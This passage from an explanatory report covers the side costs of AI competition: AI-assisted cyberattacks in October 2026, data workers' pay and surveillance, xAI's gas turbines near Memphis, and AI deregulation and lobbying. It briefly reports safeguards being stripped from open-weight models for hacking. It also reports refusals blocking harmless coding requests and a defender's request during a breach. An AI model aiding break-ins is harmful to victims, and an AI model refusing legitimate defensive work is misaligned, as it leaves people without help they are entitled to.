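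Chinese open models' share of usage on OpenRouter rose from 1.2% in late 2024 to nearly 30% a year later, and Alibaba's Qwen models have passed a billion downloads. But OpenRouter serves mainly software developers, and one company can download a model many times. Neither figure distinguishes small firms from large ones, or users in poorer countries from those in richer ones.

In poorer countries, AI may reach more people through public services than through direct sales. The National's *How emerging economies are changing the AI race* (2026) describes Bhashini, an Indian government platform that handles over 300 million translations a month in 35 languages. A pensioner can use it to file a complaint in Odia without paying for a model or knowing which one it uses. India launched Bhashini in 2022, before the recent price cuts, so much of its success is due to public investment. Other governments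 may struggle to do the same, since the developing world outside China and India has less than 3% of the world's high-performance computing capacity.

Among small firms, start-ups that buy a lot of tokens have the clearest gains. One venture investor told Nikkei Asia that Indian start-ups were cutting their costs "by an order of magnitude" with Chinese models. A shop or clinic that spends $20 a month on AI has much less to gain from a lower price, and may still lack someone with the time to set up the system and check its output.

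## Costs borne by cyberattack victims, data workers and data-centre neighbours

The price of a token does not cover all the burdens AI creates. Some fall on companies when attackers use AI to break into their systems, and on people who live beside the gas turbines that power a data centre, whether or not they are AI customers. The people who prepare training data have agreed to do the work, but they have little say over their pay, which can change from one week to the next.

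### The break-ins of October 2026

Security specialists call October 2026 "Black October". The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, lists several serious incidents from that month. Researchers using AI had found a way to attack PHP, a programming language used by about 70% of websites whose language outsiders can identify. Developers issued fixes on 21 October, and many website owners, including governments, temporarily took their sites offline as a precaution.

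According to Wilson's *What happened in Black October?*, thieves took more than $6 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and criminals stole data from Denmark's population registry. The Danes in that registry were clearly outsiders harmed by the competition over AI.

Most of the 16 security, technology and insurance firms that Reuters surveyed about that month reported large increases in break-ins, many between 30% and 100%. The figures some firms gave appear below, as reported in The Business Times' *Overwhelmed cyber firms turn away hack victims as AI-powered attacks surge*.

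| Firm | October 2026 | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| GuidePoint Security | Calls for help from regular customers up fivefold | Not stated |
| Sygnia | Attacks tripled | October 2025 |
| Cisco | Incidents more than doubled | Average for 2026 |
| Kroll | Up 72% | Same period in 2025 |
| Arctic Wolf, eSentire, Veeam | Up by about two-thirds | October 2025 or a similar period |
| LevelBlue | Up 60% | Same period in 2025 |
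| Rapid7 | Up 41% | October 2025 |
| Booz Allen Hamilton | Up 27% | Same period in 2025 |
| Sophos, Huntress | Flat | October 2025 |

These firms counted different things, and all of them sell more when customers are worried. But insurers, who lose money when claims rise, saw the same trend. Tokio Marine, one of Japan's largest, received three times as many cyber claims in October as usual, and its rival Sompo received two and a half times its average, according to The Straits Times' *AI-fuelled cyberattacks drive claims surge at Japan insurers*. Clients of the insurance broker Marsh reported 105 cyber incidents in the last two weeks of October, compared with 48 in the last two weeks of May (CNA's *AI advances coincide with sharp rise in cyber incidents, Marsh data shows*).

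The security company Rapid7 recorded a sharp rise in minor intrusions, while severe incidents stayed level. Its vice-president, Christiaan Beek, said the increase was part of a year-long climb and was wary of the idea that hackers with AI were overwhelming defenders.

Sygnia, an Israeli firm that investigates computer break-ins, turned away as many victims on 29 October as it had from January to June. Its chief executive, Guy Segal, did not say how many that was. A firm with no spare staff will probably serve its existing clients first, so an organisation that has never hired a security company is likely to wait longest.

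### Did small organisations suffer most?

There is good reason to expect attackers to turn to smaller targets, because AI can make robbing them profitable. From late September, one hacker used AI agents to try to break into over 1,200 websites and succeeded at about 100 companies. The AI tools cost around $5,000, or about $50 for each successful break-in, according to Forlini (2026), in *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks*. Suppose the same break-in would cost $2,000 if a skilled person did it. An attacker who could steal $1,000 from a shop would then lose money by robbing it. At $50, the attacker would make a profit of $950.

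Insurance data from before October support this argument. The insurer Coalition found that claims for business email compromise, in which criminals use email to trick a company into sending them money, became about 30% more frequent between the second half of 2024 and the second half of 2025. The increase disproportionately affected the smallest businesses, which attackers had mostly ignored (IT-Online's *AI phishing puts SMEs in firing line* (2026)).

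The October figures do not show the same pattern. The two firms with flat counts, Sophos and Huntress, mostly serve smaller organisations. Of the 661 cases in Sophos' *Nowhere, man* (2026), 84% came from organisations with fewer than 1,000 employees and 56% from those with 250 or fewer. Those cases end in October 2025, but Sophos is unlikely to have replaced most of its customers within a year. Huntress concentrates on mid-sized businesses and the contractors who manage small businesses' computers, according to SC Awards Europe's *Huntress Managed Security Platform*.

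Huntress's incident count stayed flat while its customer base grew by about 35%, from 200,000 organisations in August 2025 (Huntress, 2025) to over 270,000 businesses by July 2026 (Huntress, 2026). The average customer therefore had about a quarter fewer incidents. If small organisations in general had been hit hardest in October, Huntress should have noticed.

But its customers are unusual among small firms because they pay someone to watch their systems day and night. A bakery with no security company does not appear in any firm's count, even if it loses everything in its bank account. Counts also depend on what a security firm sells. Sophos recorded a fourfold rise in attempted email fraud in its 2025 cases, but suspects that its new hourly service caused the rise by making small investigations affordable.

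The evidence suggests that small organisations are less able to cope with attacks, though it does not show that attackers hit them hardest in October. In a 2025 survey, only 8.8% of small and medium-sized businesses in Japan had cyber insurance. Even the small firms that Sophos protects may have paid more, since its billable hours rose by 23% while its number of cases stayed flat. Wilson reports that the economist Noah Smith worries that every business may soon need sophisticated AI security to stay open, and that this would crush smaller ones.

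### How far competition explains the attacks

Developers compete to sell models that write good code, and improving a model's coding also makes it better at hacking. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Fortune that attacks by AI agents have grown mainly because the agents code better and act more independently. Competition also spreads hacking ability quickly, because developers who are behind publish open-weight models, and anyone can strip the safeguards from these. In the September attacks, the hacker combined models from DeepSeek, a Chinese firm, with Claude Code, made by its American competitor Anthropic.

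A large developer earns almost nothing from a $5,000 customer, so it would lose very little revenue by refusing to serve hackers. But it has difficulty telling them apart from ordinary programmers. The stricter classifier that Anthropic added to Fable 5 in June also blocked more harmless coding requests. Programmers whose requests keep being refused can switch to a rival, so competition for their business makes strict safeguards expensive.

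AI models' refusals can also hurt people defending against cyberattacks. During the July break-in at Hugging Face, the company first asked a closed model for help, but the model's safeguards blocked the request. Hugging Face then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, which was available as an alternative because of rivalry among developers.

Without competition, attackers would probably still have got capable models, but later. The delay would have given defenders more time to repair their software, which was also the purpose of giving them Mythos first. Researchers at Google found that the number of software flaws disclosed each month doubled in 2026 because of AI. Many of these disclosures come with a repair. In October Microsoft issued its largest update ever, for over 1,400 flaws, and a team led by an OpenAI initiative developed the fixes for PHP. But understaffed organisations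 still have to find time to install all these repairs.

Victims' own weaknesses account for part of the harm. In 59% of Sophos' cases, the organisation lacked multi-factor authentication, a second check on top of a password. In the year to October 2025, Sophos could prove only one use of generative AI by an attacker, a faked video that the target reported at once. By November 2026, Meredith Schnur of Marsh attributed "a significant number" of incidents to AI, though she gave no figure. The change is consistent with the rapid improvement of models during 2026, but attackers rarely leave proof of which tools they used.

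### From the developer to the data worker

Some data workers were also victims of a cyberattack. In spring 2026 the intermediary Mercor disclosed that attackers had got into its systems. At least seven class-action lawsuits allege that the breach exposed recordings of contractors' job interviews, scans of their faces and screenshots of their computers, according to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026). Mercor strongly disputes the claims. If they are true, close monitoring of contractors made the breach worse by creating screenshots that could be exposed.

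Companies such as OpenAI and Meta pay brokers to produce particular kinds of data. The brokers recruit people, divide the work into tasks, and check and pay for the results. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* names Mercor, Surge, Outlier, DataAnnotation and Micro1 among these brokers. Outlier has more than 900,000 freelancers and belongs to Scale AI, in which Meta holds a 49% stake. Mercor does not tell its workers whose model they are training, according to Futurism's *Companies Just Learned a Brutal Lesson About Training AI*.

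When the company at the top of this chain changes its plans, workers are quickly affected. Bianet describes a communications specialist, called Victoria in the article, who joined a project for a leading AI developer after her main client ran short of money. At first she enjoyed watching her earnings rise. Then the developer sharply cut the time allowed for each task, and she received no pay for tasks that ran over. The number of people on the project also tripled, which would leave each person with a third as much work on average if the number of tasks stayed the same.

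Data workers' pay varies enormously. The figures below come from research by Julián Posada of Yale University, as summarised in Infobae's *Las plataformas que entrenan IA contratan a médicos y abogados* (2026).

| Work | Pay |
|---|---|
| Doctors in the United States assessing AI answers for Outlier | Up to $180 an hour (advertised) |
| Work in Swahili in Tanzania for Outlier | Up to $12.50 an hour (advertised) |
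| Work in Tagalog in the Philippines for Outlier | Up to $7.50 an hour (advertised) |
| A designer labelling videos for Meta | $21 an hour, then $16 |
| A Venezuelan teacher's first day labelling images | Just over $2 for the day |

The advertised rates are maximums, and some workers say they received far less. Steve McKinney, who worked for Outlier in California, alleges that it promised him $25 an hour but paid only a fraction of that. The journalist Josh Dzieza, who interviewed over 30 workers, reports that the designer's project ended and the same work reappeared days later under another name for 24% less pay. Nearly all the workers he interviewed described growing demands, less time for each task and falling pay. People with complaints may have been more willing to talk to a journalist, so the interviews are not a reliable measure of how common the pattern is.

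Contract terms leave most of the risk with the worker. Outlier may delay or suspend payment during an investigation, and may close an account without notice and for any reason. Posada found the same wording in the 2021 terms of Remotasks, an older Scale AI platform for lower-paid work. Pay rates have risen because doctors and lawyers now do some of the work, but that clause has not changed.

Some of the work is also distressing. The Los Angeles Times article *Surge AI is latest San Francisco startup accused of misclassifying its workers* (2025) reports that contractors sued Scale AI in January 2025, alleging that they had to sort through "depraved images" and other disturbing content, and that some developed post-traumatic stress disorder. Workers have to look at such material because developers want their models to recognise and refuse it. These allegations do not show how many workers were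 affected, but they describe a harm that an hourly rate can easily fail to reflect.

Outlier's bonuses encourage people to work fast. Thomas Le Bonniec, who studied the platform for two years, told Reuters that it offered $100 to $200 for completing 200 tasks in 24 hours. A person who slept for eight of those hours would have to finish a task every 4.8 minutes for the other 16.

### What the brokers answer and what workers have tried

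In October 2026 the European privacy group noyb filed five complaints against Scale AI in France, Italy, the Netherlands and Austria. CNA's *Privacy group files complaints against Scale AI over alleged worker surveillance* reports the allegation that up to 19 trackers monitor Outlier's workers, and that some record keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds. Investigators found they could reconstruct a whole working session as a video from the resulting file.

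Scale AI rejected the complaints the next day, according to The Straits Times' *Scale AI rejects claims it illegally surveils AI-training workers*. The company said that it uses ordinary tools, with workers' consent, to check identities, prevent fraud and pay people accurately. It added that workers who use its separate screen-recording tool turn it on themselves, and that everyone knows the pay rate before accepting a task.

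Brokers have a problem with fraud, since a worker paid to write original answers could copy them from a chatbot. But a worker's consent means less if they would otherwise have no work, and knowing the hourly rate helps little if the time allowed for a task can shrink. Scale AI has also described its work as a source of flexible opportunities, which may well be true for someone with a full-time job who adds a few hours in the evening.

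Most of the disputes in American courts are over whether the workers are independent contractors or employees, who are entitled to a minimum wage, overtime and expenses. In McKinney's case, which has gone furthest, Scale AI and the other defendants agreed to pay $12.5 million to settle claims over unpaid wages and expenses, but denied breaking the law. Lawyers may receive up to $4.2 million of it, which would leave about $8.3 million for the workers before other costs. A judge in San Francisco held the final hearing on 30 October 2026 and had not ruled by 17 November.

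Similar lawsuits accuse Surge AI of requiring unpaid training and setting nearly impossible time limits. They also accuse Mercor of controlling contractors' rates and hours while monitoring their screens. In July 2026, another suit accused an AI training platform of wrongly treating thousands of college students and others as contractors (Morse, 2026, in *AI Training Platform Misclassifies College Workers, Suit Says*).

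These workers have acted together mainly through class actions, which suit people who have never met. Other ways are harder, and a broker that can close an account for any reason doesn't have to explain closing an organiser's. McKinney's lawsuit alleges that workers who questioned their pay in the company's chat system abruptly lost access to it. Four workers asked Outlier for copies of their data between December 2025 and May 2026, and according to the noyb complaints, none received an answer.

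A broker of data work can leave a country. Scale AI's Remotasks platform ended its hourly programme in Venezuela in 2021 and shut down in Kenya, Nigeria and Pakistan in March 2024. Scale AI said it had given three weeks' notice, then admitted that the Kenyan workers never received it because of operational errors. Workers in one country have little to gain from a strike if the broker can send the tasks elsewhere.

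Competition between developers has created demand for specialist data workers and high pay for some of them, but it also brings sudden changes of plan and heavy secrecy. After the break-in at Mercor, Meta paused its work with the company. Futurism suggests that clients mainly feared exposing their training methods to rivals. Whatever the motive, such a pause leaves the people on those projects without work.

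Low pay has causes older than the AI race. The Venezuelan teacher earned his $2 in 2020, two years before ChatGPT, when his country was in an economic crisis and he had few other ways to earn money. Mercor says it accepts 1–2% of applicants, or one in every 50 to 100. With so many applicants, a broker could hold pay down even if its clients were in no hurry.

### Gas turbines outside Memphis

xAI's case shows most directly how hurry can harm bystanders. Its Colossus 2 data centre stands in Memphis, Tennessee, and gets electricity from a gas-fired power plant just over the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. The NAACP, an American civil rights organisation, argues that xAI's demand had outgrown what the local grid could supply, so the company brought in gas turbines on trailers.

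| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2025 | Mississippi's environmental regulator tells xAI that the turbines need no air permit |
| August–December 2025 | xAI installs at least 27 turbines, according to the NAACP |
| March 2026 | xAI receives a permit for 41 turbines at a permanent plant |
| April 2026 | The NAACP sues under the Clean Air Act, the main US law on air pollution |
| 19 October 2026 | A federal judge rules that the US government cannot end the case on its own |
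| 30 October 2026 | The same judge refuses xAI's request to dismiss the case |
| 30 November 2026 | The US government asks for permission to appeal |
| July 2027 | xAI's own deadline for removing the temporary turbines |

The regulator granted the exemption because it considered the turbines mobile, as each sat on a trailer, and temporary, as each would stay for less than 12 months. Judge Debra Brown ruled that the plant is not a mobile source under the federal rules that Mississippi has adopted, because the turbines don't propel themselves and nothing is meant to pull them while they run (Stan, 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*).

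The ruling lets the case continue but does not decide whether xAI broke the law, as Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026) points out. The ruling also had no immediate effect on the regulator, which said it was not a party to the case and was not bound by the order.

The number of turbines is uncertain. The NAACP counted at least 27 in Southaven in its complaint, and its lawyers later spoke of at least 35 at what they call the Colossus site. A Mississippi Today article, reprinted by Broadband Breakfast as *SpaceXAI Started Southaven Data Center Construction Without Water Permits, Mississippi Alleges*, reports that the regulator had let xAI run 69 without a permit. (SpaceX has renamed the company SpaceXAI.) The figures may refer to different dates or sites.

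### What the turbines could emit

The NAACP's lawyers estimate that the 27 turbines could release over 1,700 tons of smog-forming nitrogen oxides a year, along with about 500 tons of carbon monoxide, 180 tons of fine particles and 19 tons of formaldehyde, which can cause cancer. These emissions could make the plant one of the largest industrial sources of smog in the region, according to IBTimes UK's *NAACP Slams Elon Musk's xAI Data Center As A 'Potential Death Sentence'*.

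These figures are estimates of what the turbines could emit, not measurements of pollution near people's homes, which also depends on wind and distance. Turbines that ran half the time would emit roughly half as much, but if xAI runs 69 turbines, the total could be well above the estimate. According to the complaint, the nearby communities are mostly Black and already have unusually high rates of respiratory illness, so the same amount of pollution could do more damage there than elsewhere.

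xAI also began building on about 30 acres in Southaven without the permits that protect streams from construction runoff. State inspectors discovered this in July 2026. At one site, beside a creek, they found that the company had taken no steps to protect the storm drains. xAI told investors that the fines could reach $6.1 million. At the maximum of $25,000 a day, that is 244 days of violations at one site, or 122 days at two. The company says it is cooperating with the regulator to settle the matter.

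### Why a fine may not slow a data centre down

xAI received the permit for its permanent plant about seven months after the first temporary turbines arrived. If it had waited for that permit before generating any power, it might have lost most of those seven months. By Amodei's estimate of the gap between developers, a wait of that length could have cost xAI its place in the race.

The NAACP is asking for penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation, which is small compared with what xAI could earn from renting computing power to Anthropic. That agreement is worth up to $15 billion a year, or about $41 million a day. One violation at the maximum rate would cost xAI 0.3% of that income. If the court counted each of the 27 turbines as a separate violation, the penalty would be $3.4 million a day, or about 8%. In Choi and colleagues' terms, liability L is far too low to make the company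 wait.

Penalties of this kind normally go to the US Treasury, so they would do little for a neighbour with asthma. The NAACP also wants an order to install pollution controls, which would help more.

Competition is only part of the explanation. A company with no rivals would also want to avoid leaving billions of dollars' worth of chips idle for lack of electricity. The regulator had also told xAI in advance that it needed no permit. xAI plans to build a $20 billion data centre in Southaven next, and a state hoping to attract such an investment has its own reason to interpret the rules generously. The company's haste and the state's wish for investment both contributed, and the neighbours had no part in either decision.

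### Bills, taxes and local opposition

By generating its own power, xAI put less strain on the grid than if it had drawn the same amount from the local utility. People nearby may therefore get more pollution but a smaller increase in their electricity bills. A data centre that relies on the grid may cause less pollution nearby but increase bills more, because the utility may have to build power stations and lines for it, often far from the data centre.

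How much households then pay depends on how the people who set electricity rates divide the cost. Suppose that new equipment for a data centre costs $100 million a year and that the utility has 500,000 household customers. If the data centre pays the whole cost, household bills do not change. If it pays 60%, the other $40 million adds $80 a year to each household's bill. If it pays $120 million, because it also contributes to the upkeep of the existing grid, each household's bill could fall by $40 a year.

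The risk also depends on how long the data centre stays. A utility may need 30 years to recover the cost of a power station, but an AI developer can change its plans within a year. If the developer leaves early, the remaining customers have to pay for a power station they don't need. A long contract with a minimum payment protects them better than a low price in the first year.

Tax revenue can compensate a community for part of the harm, but it does not always go to the people harmed. Colossus 2 is in Tennessee and the plant that powers it is in Mississippi, so Tennessee gets the taxes on the data centre while Mississippi gets the pollution from the turbines. xAI's next data centre will be in Southaven itself, so the town should receive more of the revenue. The amount depends partly on the tax exemptions a state grants, and places competing for the same investment have a reason to grant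 large ones.

Chen (2026), in *Judge says xAI must face NAACP lawsuit on data center pollution*, notes a growing aversion to data centres among people who live near them. Opponents have most influence before construction begins, when a company still needs permits and could lose money by waiting. xAI's turbines had been in place for months when the NAACP sued, so the company could argue that an order to turn them off would force it to "precipitously shut down" services that the US government and millions of other users depend on. Installing equipment first therefore saves a company time and also weakens its neighbours' position.

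The neighbours also face the federal government, a much stronger opponent than a single company. In October the Justice Department filed a claim against the NAACP, asking the court to declare that the government can end the lawsuit (Moltzen, 2026, in *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*). After Brown refused, the government sought permission to appeal (Setty, 2026, in *Feds Seek Appeal On Bid To End NAACP's XAI Pollution Suit*). The law firm Arnold & Porter expects the outcome to affect lawsuits by citizens' groups far beyond this case (*Court Rejects Government's Power To Dismiss Citizen Suits*, 2026).

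The NAACP has also asked for a preliminary injunction, which would restrict the turbines while the case continues. Brown had not decided on the request when she issued her October ruling, according to TecnoAndroid's *SpaceXAI, la causa NAACP sulle turbine a gas va avanti*. xAI plans to remove the temporary turbines by July 2027, nearly two years after the first ones arrived. If an appeal delays the case by eight months, the turbines could be gone before any court decides whether they needed a permit.

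## How the argument about winning the race changes the law

Governments could make AI companies prevent more of these harms or pay for them. Opponents of such laws often reply that strict rules would let a rival country win. Announcing a Senate hearing in 2025, the Republican senator Ted Cruz said the way to beat China was to innovate faster, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) calls this reasoning the "Regulation Sacrifice" and argues that acting on it makes every country less safe.

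### What has to be true for looser rules to pay off

The argument about winning the race holds only if light regulation produces a lasting lead, safety rules slow developers enough to matter, and the leading country ends up safer.

Supporters have good reasons to expect a lasting lead. Few rivals can afford data centres that cost billions of dollars, export controls keep the best chips from China, and customers who have built AI into their software find it expensive to switch. But on the Arena leaderboard, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025, even though the United States had about ten times as much AI compute. Epoch AI's estimates for 2026 still put the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, only months behind the best closed ones.

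A short lead weakens the first assumption but strengthens the second. If a country is four months ahead, a six-month safety review puts it two months behind, while a two-week review barely reduces its lead. Chinese regulators held back Baidu's ERNIE Bot for about six months while they finished a security assessment, but most leading Chinese models later passed in weeks, once companies had standard paperwork.

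Abiri goes further and argues that good rules can speed companies up. Britain's financial regulator let firms test new products under supervision, which cut their authorisation time by 40%. Firms that completed the tests attracted 6.6 times as much investment as their peers, though stronger firms may have been more likely to complete them. American drug regulators cut their median review time from 26.6 months to 9.9, but even that is longer than the usual gap between leading AI developers. Rules can also hurt small firms. The Dodd-Frank Act, passed after the 2008 financial crisis, added over $50 billion a year to American banks' costs, and small banks bore a disproportionate share.

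The best argument for the third assumption is that democracies should reach AGI before authoritarian governments can use it to entrench surveillance and repression. Its defenders add that safety researchers need the newest models to learn how to control them. Abiri replies that researchers with full access already struggle to stop models deceiving people, and that mandatory testing doesn't have to prevent their research. Whatever the leader builds also soon spreads, so removing safeguards gives rivals and criminals the same dangerous abilities. The hacker in the September website attacks used both American and Chinese models, which is consistent with this. But an American law could have restrained only the American developer, which shows a limit of national rules.

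### Do rivals deregulate in response to each other?

Abiri's title suggests that each country loosens its rules because it fears the other will. In January 2025 President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI safety. Trump's adviser David Sacks complained that the order had "hamstrung American AI companies" regardless of whether China would restrict its own. China had relaxed its own plans in July 2023, when it dropped a draft requirement for every generative AI service to obtain a licence first.

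Fear of a rival may discourage new rules in both countries, whether or not the rival has loosened its own. The evidence supports this better than the stronger claim that one country loosened its rules in response to the other. China dropped its licence requirement three months before President Biden issued the American order and 18 months before Trump revoked it. China also kept mandatory security assessments and strict rules on content. Abiri acknowledges that outsiders have to infer Beijing's motives from public statements.

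Companies have reasons to encourage that fear. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argues that talk of an arms race wins them government support and makes calls for accountability seem harmful to the nation. According to the institute, opponents of regulation used the argument against a federal data protection law, antitrust reforms in 2022 and a bill on AI accountability. In a 2025 submission to the US government, OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030", criticised state AI laws and presented the freedom to train models on copyrighted work as a security matter.

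But a government that sees AI as a strategic asset also has a reason to control it. Export controls have cost Nvidia sales, and one forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5. After Anthropic previewed Mythos, fear for national security led the Trump administration to consider requiring government clearance before developers released some frontier models. Kevin Hassett, a senior economic adviser, compared the idea to drug approval, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*. In June, the administration settled for a voluntary system.

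### Europe delays some of its strictest duties

The European Union's AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. Many of these duties were to begin on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them. Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen said that the necessary standards and guidelines were not ready and that the delay was "not about backing down from the rules". TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027* cites media reports that American and European technology firms had lobbied for looser rules and that the US government had also raised concerns.

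The European Parliament approved the changes in June 2026, and they took effect on 27 July. The table draws on National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) and Mondaq's *EU AI Act*.

| Rule | People it mainly protects | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for AI used in hiring, education, credit and policing | Job applicants, students, borrowers, suspects | Delayed by 16 months, to 2 December 2027 |
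| Duties for AI inside products such as medical devices and toys | Patients, children | Delayed to 2 August 2028 |
| AI Act duties for machinery | Workers | Replaced by machinery safety rules meant to protect them equally well |
| Telling people they are dealing with AI, and labelling deepfakes | Users and the public | Began on time in August 2026 |
| Duties for general-purpose models | The wider public | Kept |
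| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent, or of children | The people depicted | New, from 2 December 2026 |

Pala (2026) reports in *EU adopts new AI rules, postpones high-risk obligations* that industry and member states had worried that companies and regulators would not be ready for the high-risk obligations. Postponing them therefore helped those who have to obey or enforce the rules. A job applicant whom an AI system wrongly rejects in 2027 has less protection than they would have had under the original timetable.

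Competitiveness was one public argument for the changes, but not the main official reason for the delay. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) describes the aim as helping companies comply while keeping the law's main provisions. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, notes that talk of "protecting Europe's competitiveness" surrounded the package. Raposo thinks the Act demands too much and that the changes are mostly cosmetic.

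The lack of standards would justify a delay even if Europe had no rivals. It does not explain the permanent changes, which narrow the definition of a high-risk safety component and extend small firms' lighter requirements to somewhat larger firms. But if the EU had mainly wanted to catch up with American and Chinese developers, it would have had most reason to relax the duties for general-purpose models. Instead, it kept those duties and gave its AI Office new powers, including the power to carry out inspections and impose penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for continuing violations.

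### Washington tries to override the states

In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which supporters said the country needed to beat China. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Republicans later failed to attach a similar measure to another bill, then considered adding it to a package on children's online safety, according to PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption of State AI*.

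Trump acted without Congress in December 2025, issuing an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a national standard. Sacks said that 50 different sets of state rules could "jeopardize America's lead in the AI race", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026). Under the White House plan, states would keep general laws on fraud and child protection and still decide where data centres go, but could not regulate how companies develop AI.

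A better argument for a single standard is that state rules can contradict one another. Matt Schruers, head of the technology trade group CCIA, cites, for example, laws that require companies to verify users' ages but restrict the information they may keep to do it. He warns that such conflicts hurt small businesses most and may drive some services out of strict states (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

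CCIA estimates that overriding state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. But $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue that CCIA assumes would come from faster AI adoption, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Without that revenue, the estimated saving is $39 billion.

A national standard could also be strict. Alan Butler, who runs the privacy group EPIC, wants Congress to match the strongest state protections. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state lawmaker in Utah, wants states to remain free to respond to new risks. A draft bill in Congress would have stopped states from regulating AI development for three years, which he called "a lifetime in AI".

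The executive order required no vote in Congress. In July the Federal Trade Commission did invite public comments on its view that federal law already overrides state laws like Colorado's where the two conflict. EPIC replied that the commission had no such power. By late November neither the commission's theory nor the task force had led to a court ruling, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

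Colorado weakened its 2024 AI Act after xAI and the Justice Department sued over it. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, the governor signed a replacement that relies mainly on notices and, in EPIC's view, removes many important safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits may have contributed to the change, though the companies covered by the law had their own objections.

Elsewhere, states kept or added protections. CCIA asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI bill, but he signed it. The dispute also cuts across party lines. Republican-led Texas bans the development of AI that encourages suicide, and a law professor quoted in AP's *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026) said the federal plan could remove parts of the Texas law.

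In November 2026 Democrats won both houses of Congress. Sixteen days after the election, the Democrat Lori Trahan proposed changing the main House bill to override only state laws weaker than its own rules. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, has not agreed, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Congress has still not passed a general law overriding state AI rules.

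### What companies spend on lobbying

From July to September 2026, Nvidia reported spending $2.15 million on lobbying the US federal government, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million. Each amount was a record for the company. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) reports that Nvidia uses a different accounting method, so the figures are not exactly comparable. In the first half of the year, Anthropic spent $3.53 million and OpenAI $2.22 million, according to PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026).

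Older technology companies still spend more on lobbying. Google regularly spends over $3 million a quarter, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (2026). Frontier developers' lobbying costs are very small relative to their revenue. At its March revenue rate, Anthropic would take about 37 minutes to bring in what it spent on lobbying in its record quarter.

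The filings list the subjects companies lobbied on, but not necessarily the companies' positions. Anthropic, for example, lobbied on a bill that would make data-centre companies pay electricity costs that now fall on households. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) warns that such an entry does not reveal whether a company supports or opposes a measure. The entry also does not show whether the lobbying worked.

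### Two AI-funded sides in one election

Companies and their owners spent far more on the 2026 midterm elections, mostly through super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited amounts. Leading the Future wants a single, light set of federal rules, while its opponent, Public First, wants stricter rules. Leading the Future raised $50.3 million and spent $11 million between August and December 2025, according to its federal filing (Leading the Future, 2026). The table combines figures from Koltai's *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (2026), Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) and NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

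| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Main known donors | Andreessen Horowitz and its founders; OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife | Anthropic |
| Raised | $125 million | Over $100 million |
| Spent on the midterms | At least $54 million | Over $63 million, by its own count |
| Spent on Alex Bores's primary | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |
| Candidates elected | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 |

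The Public First total combines the $80 million the group had already raised with Anthropic's second gift of $20 million, made in July. Anthropic (2026) says that neither of its gifts can be used to influence elections, but money for public education can free other donors' money for campaigns. Public First's main organisation is a non-profit that doesn't have to name its donors. Leading the Future has a similar affiliate, according to Citation Needed, a project that tracks political money.

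Much of the election money on both sides of the debate over AI rules came from AI companies, their executives or their investors, so the contest was partly between competitors. A campaigner for AI regulation told Infobae that all the money was on the side of having no rules, but Public First, which supports regulation, says it spent more than its rival.

Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law, lost his primary even though Public First spent nearly twice as much supporting him as Leading the Future spent against him. After the race, OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman dropped plans to give Leading the Future another $25 million. In this case, an AI company's employees had more influence over political spending than most voters could have.

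Leading the Future's high success rate is weak evidence of its power, because it backed many candidates in safe seats. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that by late October only 5% of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Winning candidates may also take positions their donors dislike. Leading the Future spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, but he later endorsed state AI rules that its funders opposed.

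### Public opinion and the limits of spending figures

In September 2025, Gallup found that 80% of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly (Gold, 2025, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*). This comes close to a direct rejection of the race argument, but the wording Gold quotes does not mention China, so some people might still accept weaker rules if they thought a rival would otherwise win. In NBC's exit poll in November 2026, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good.

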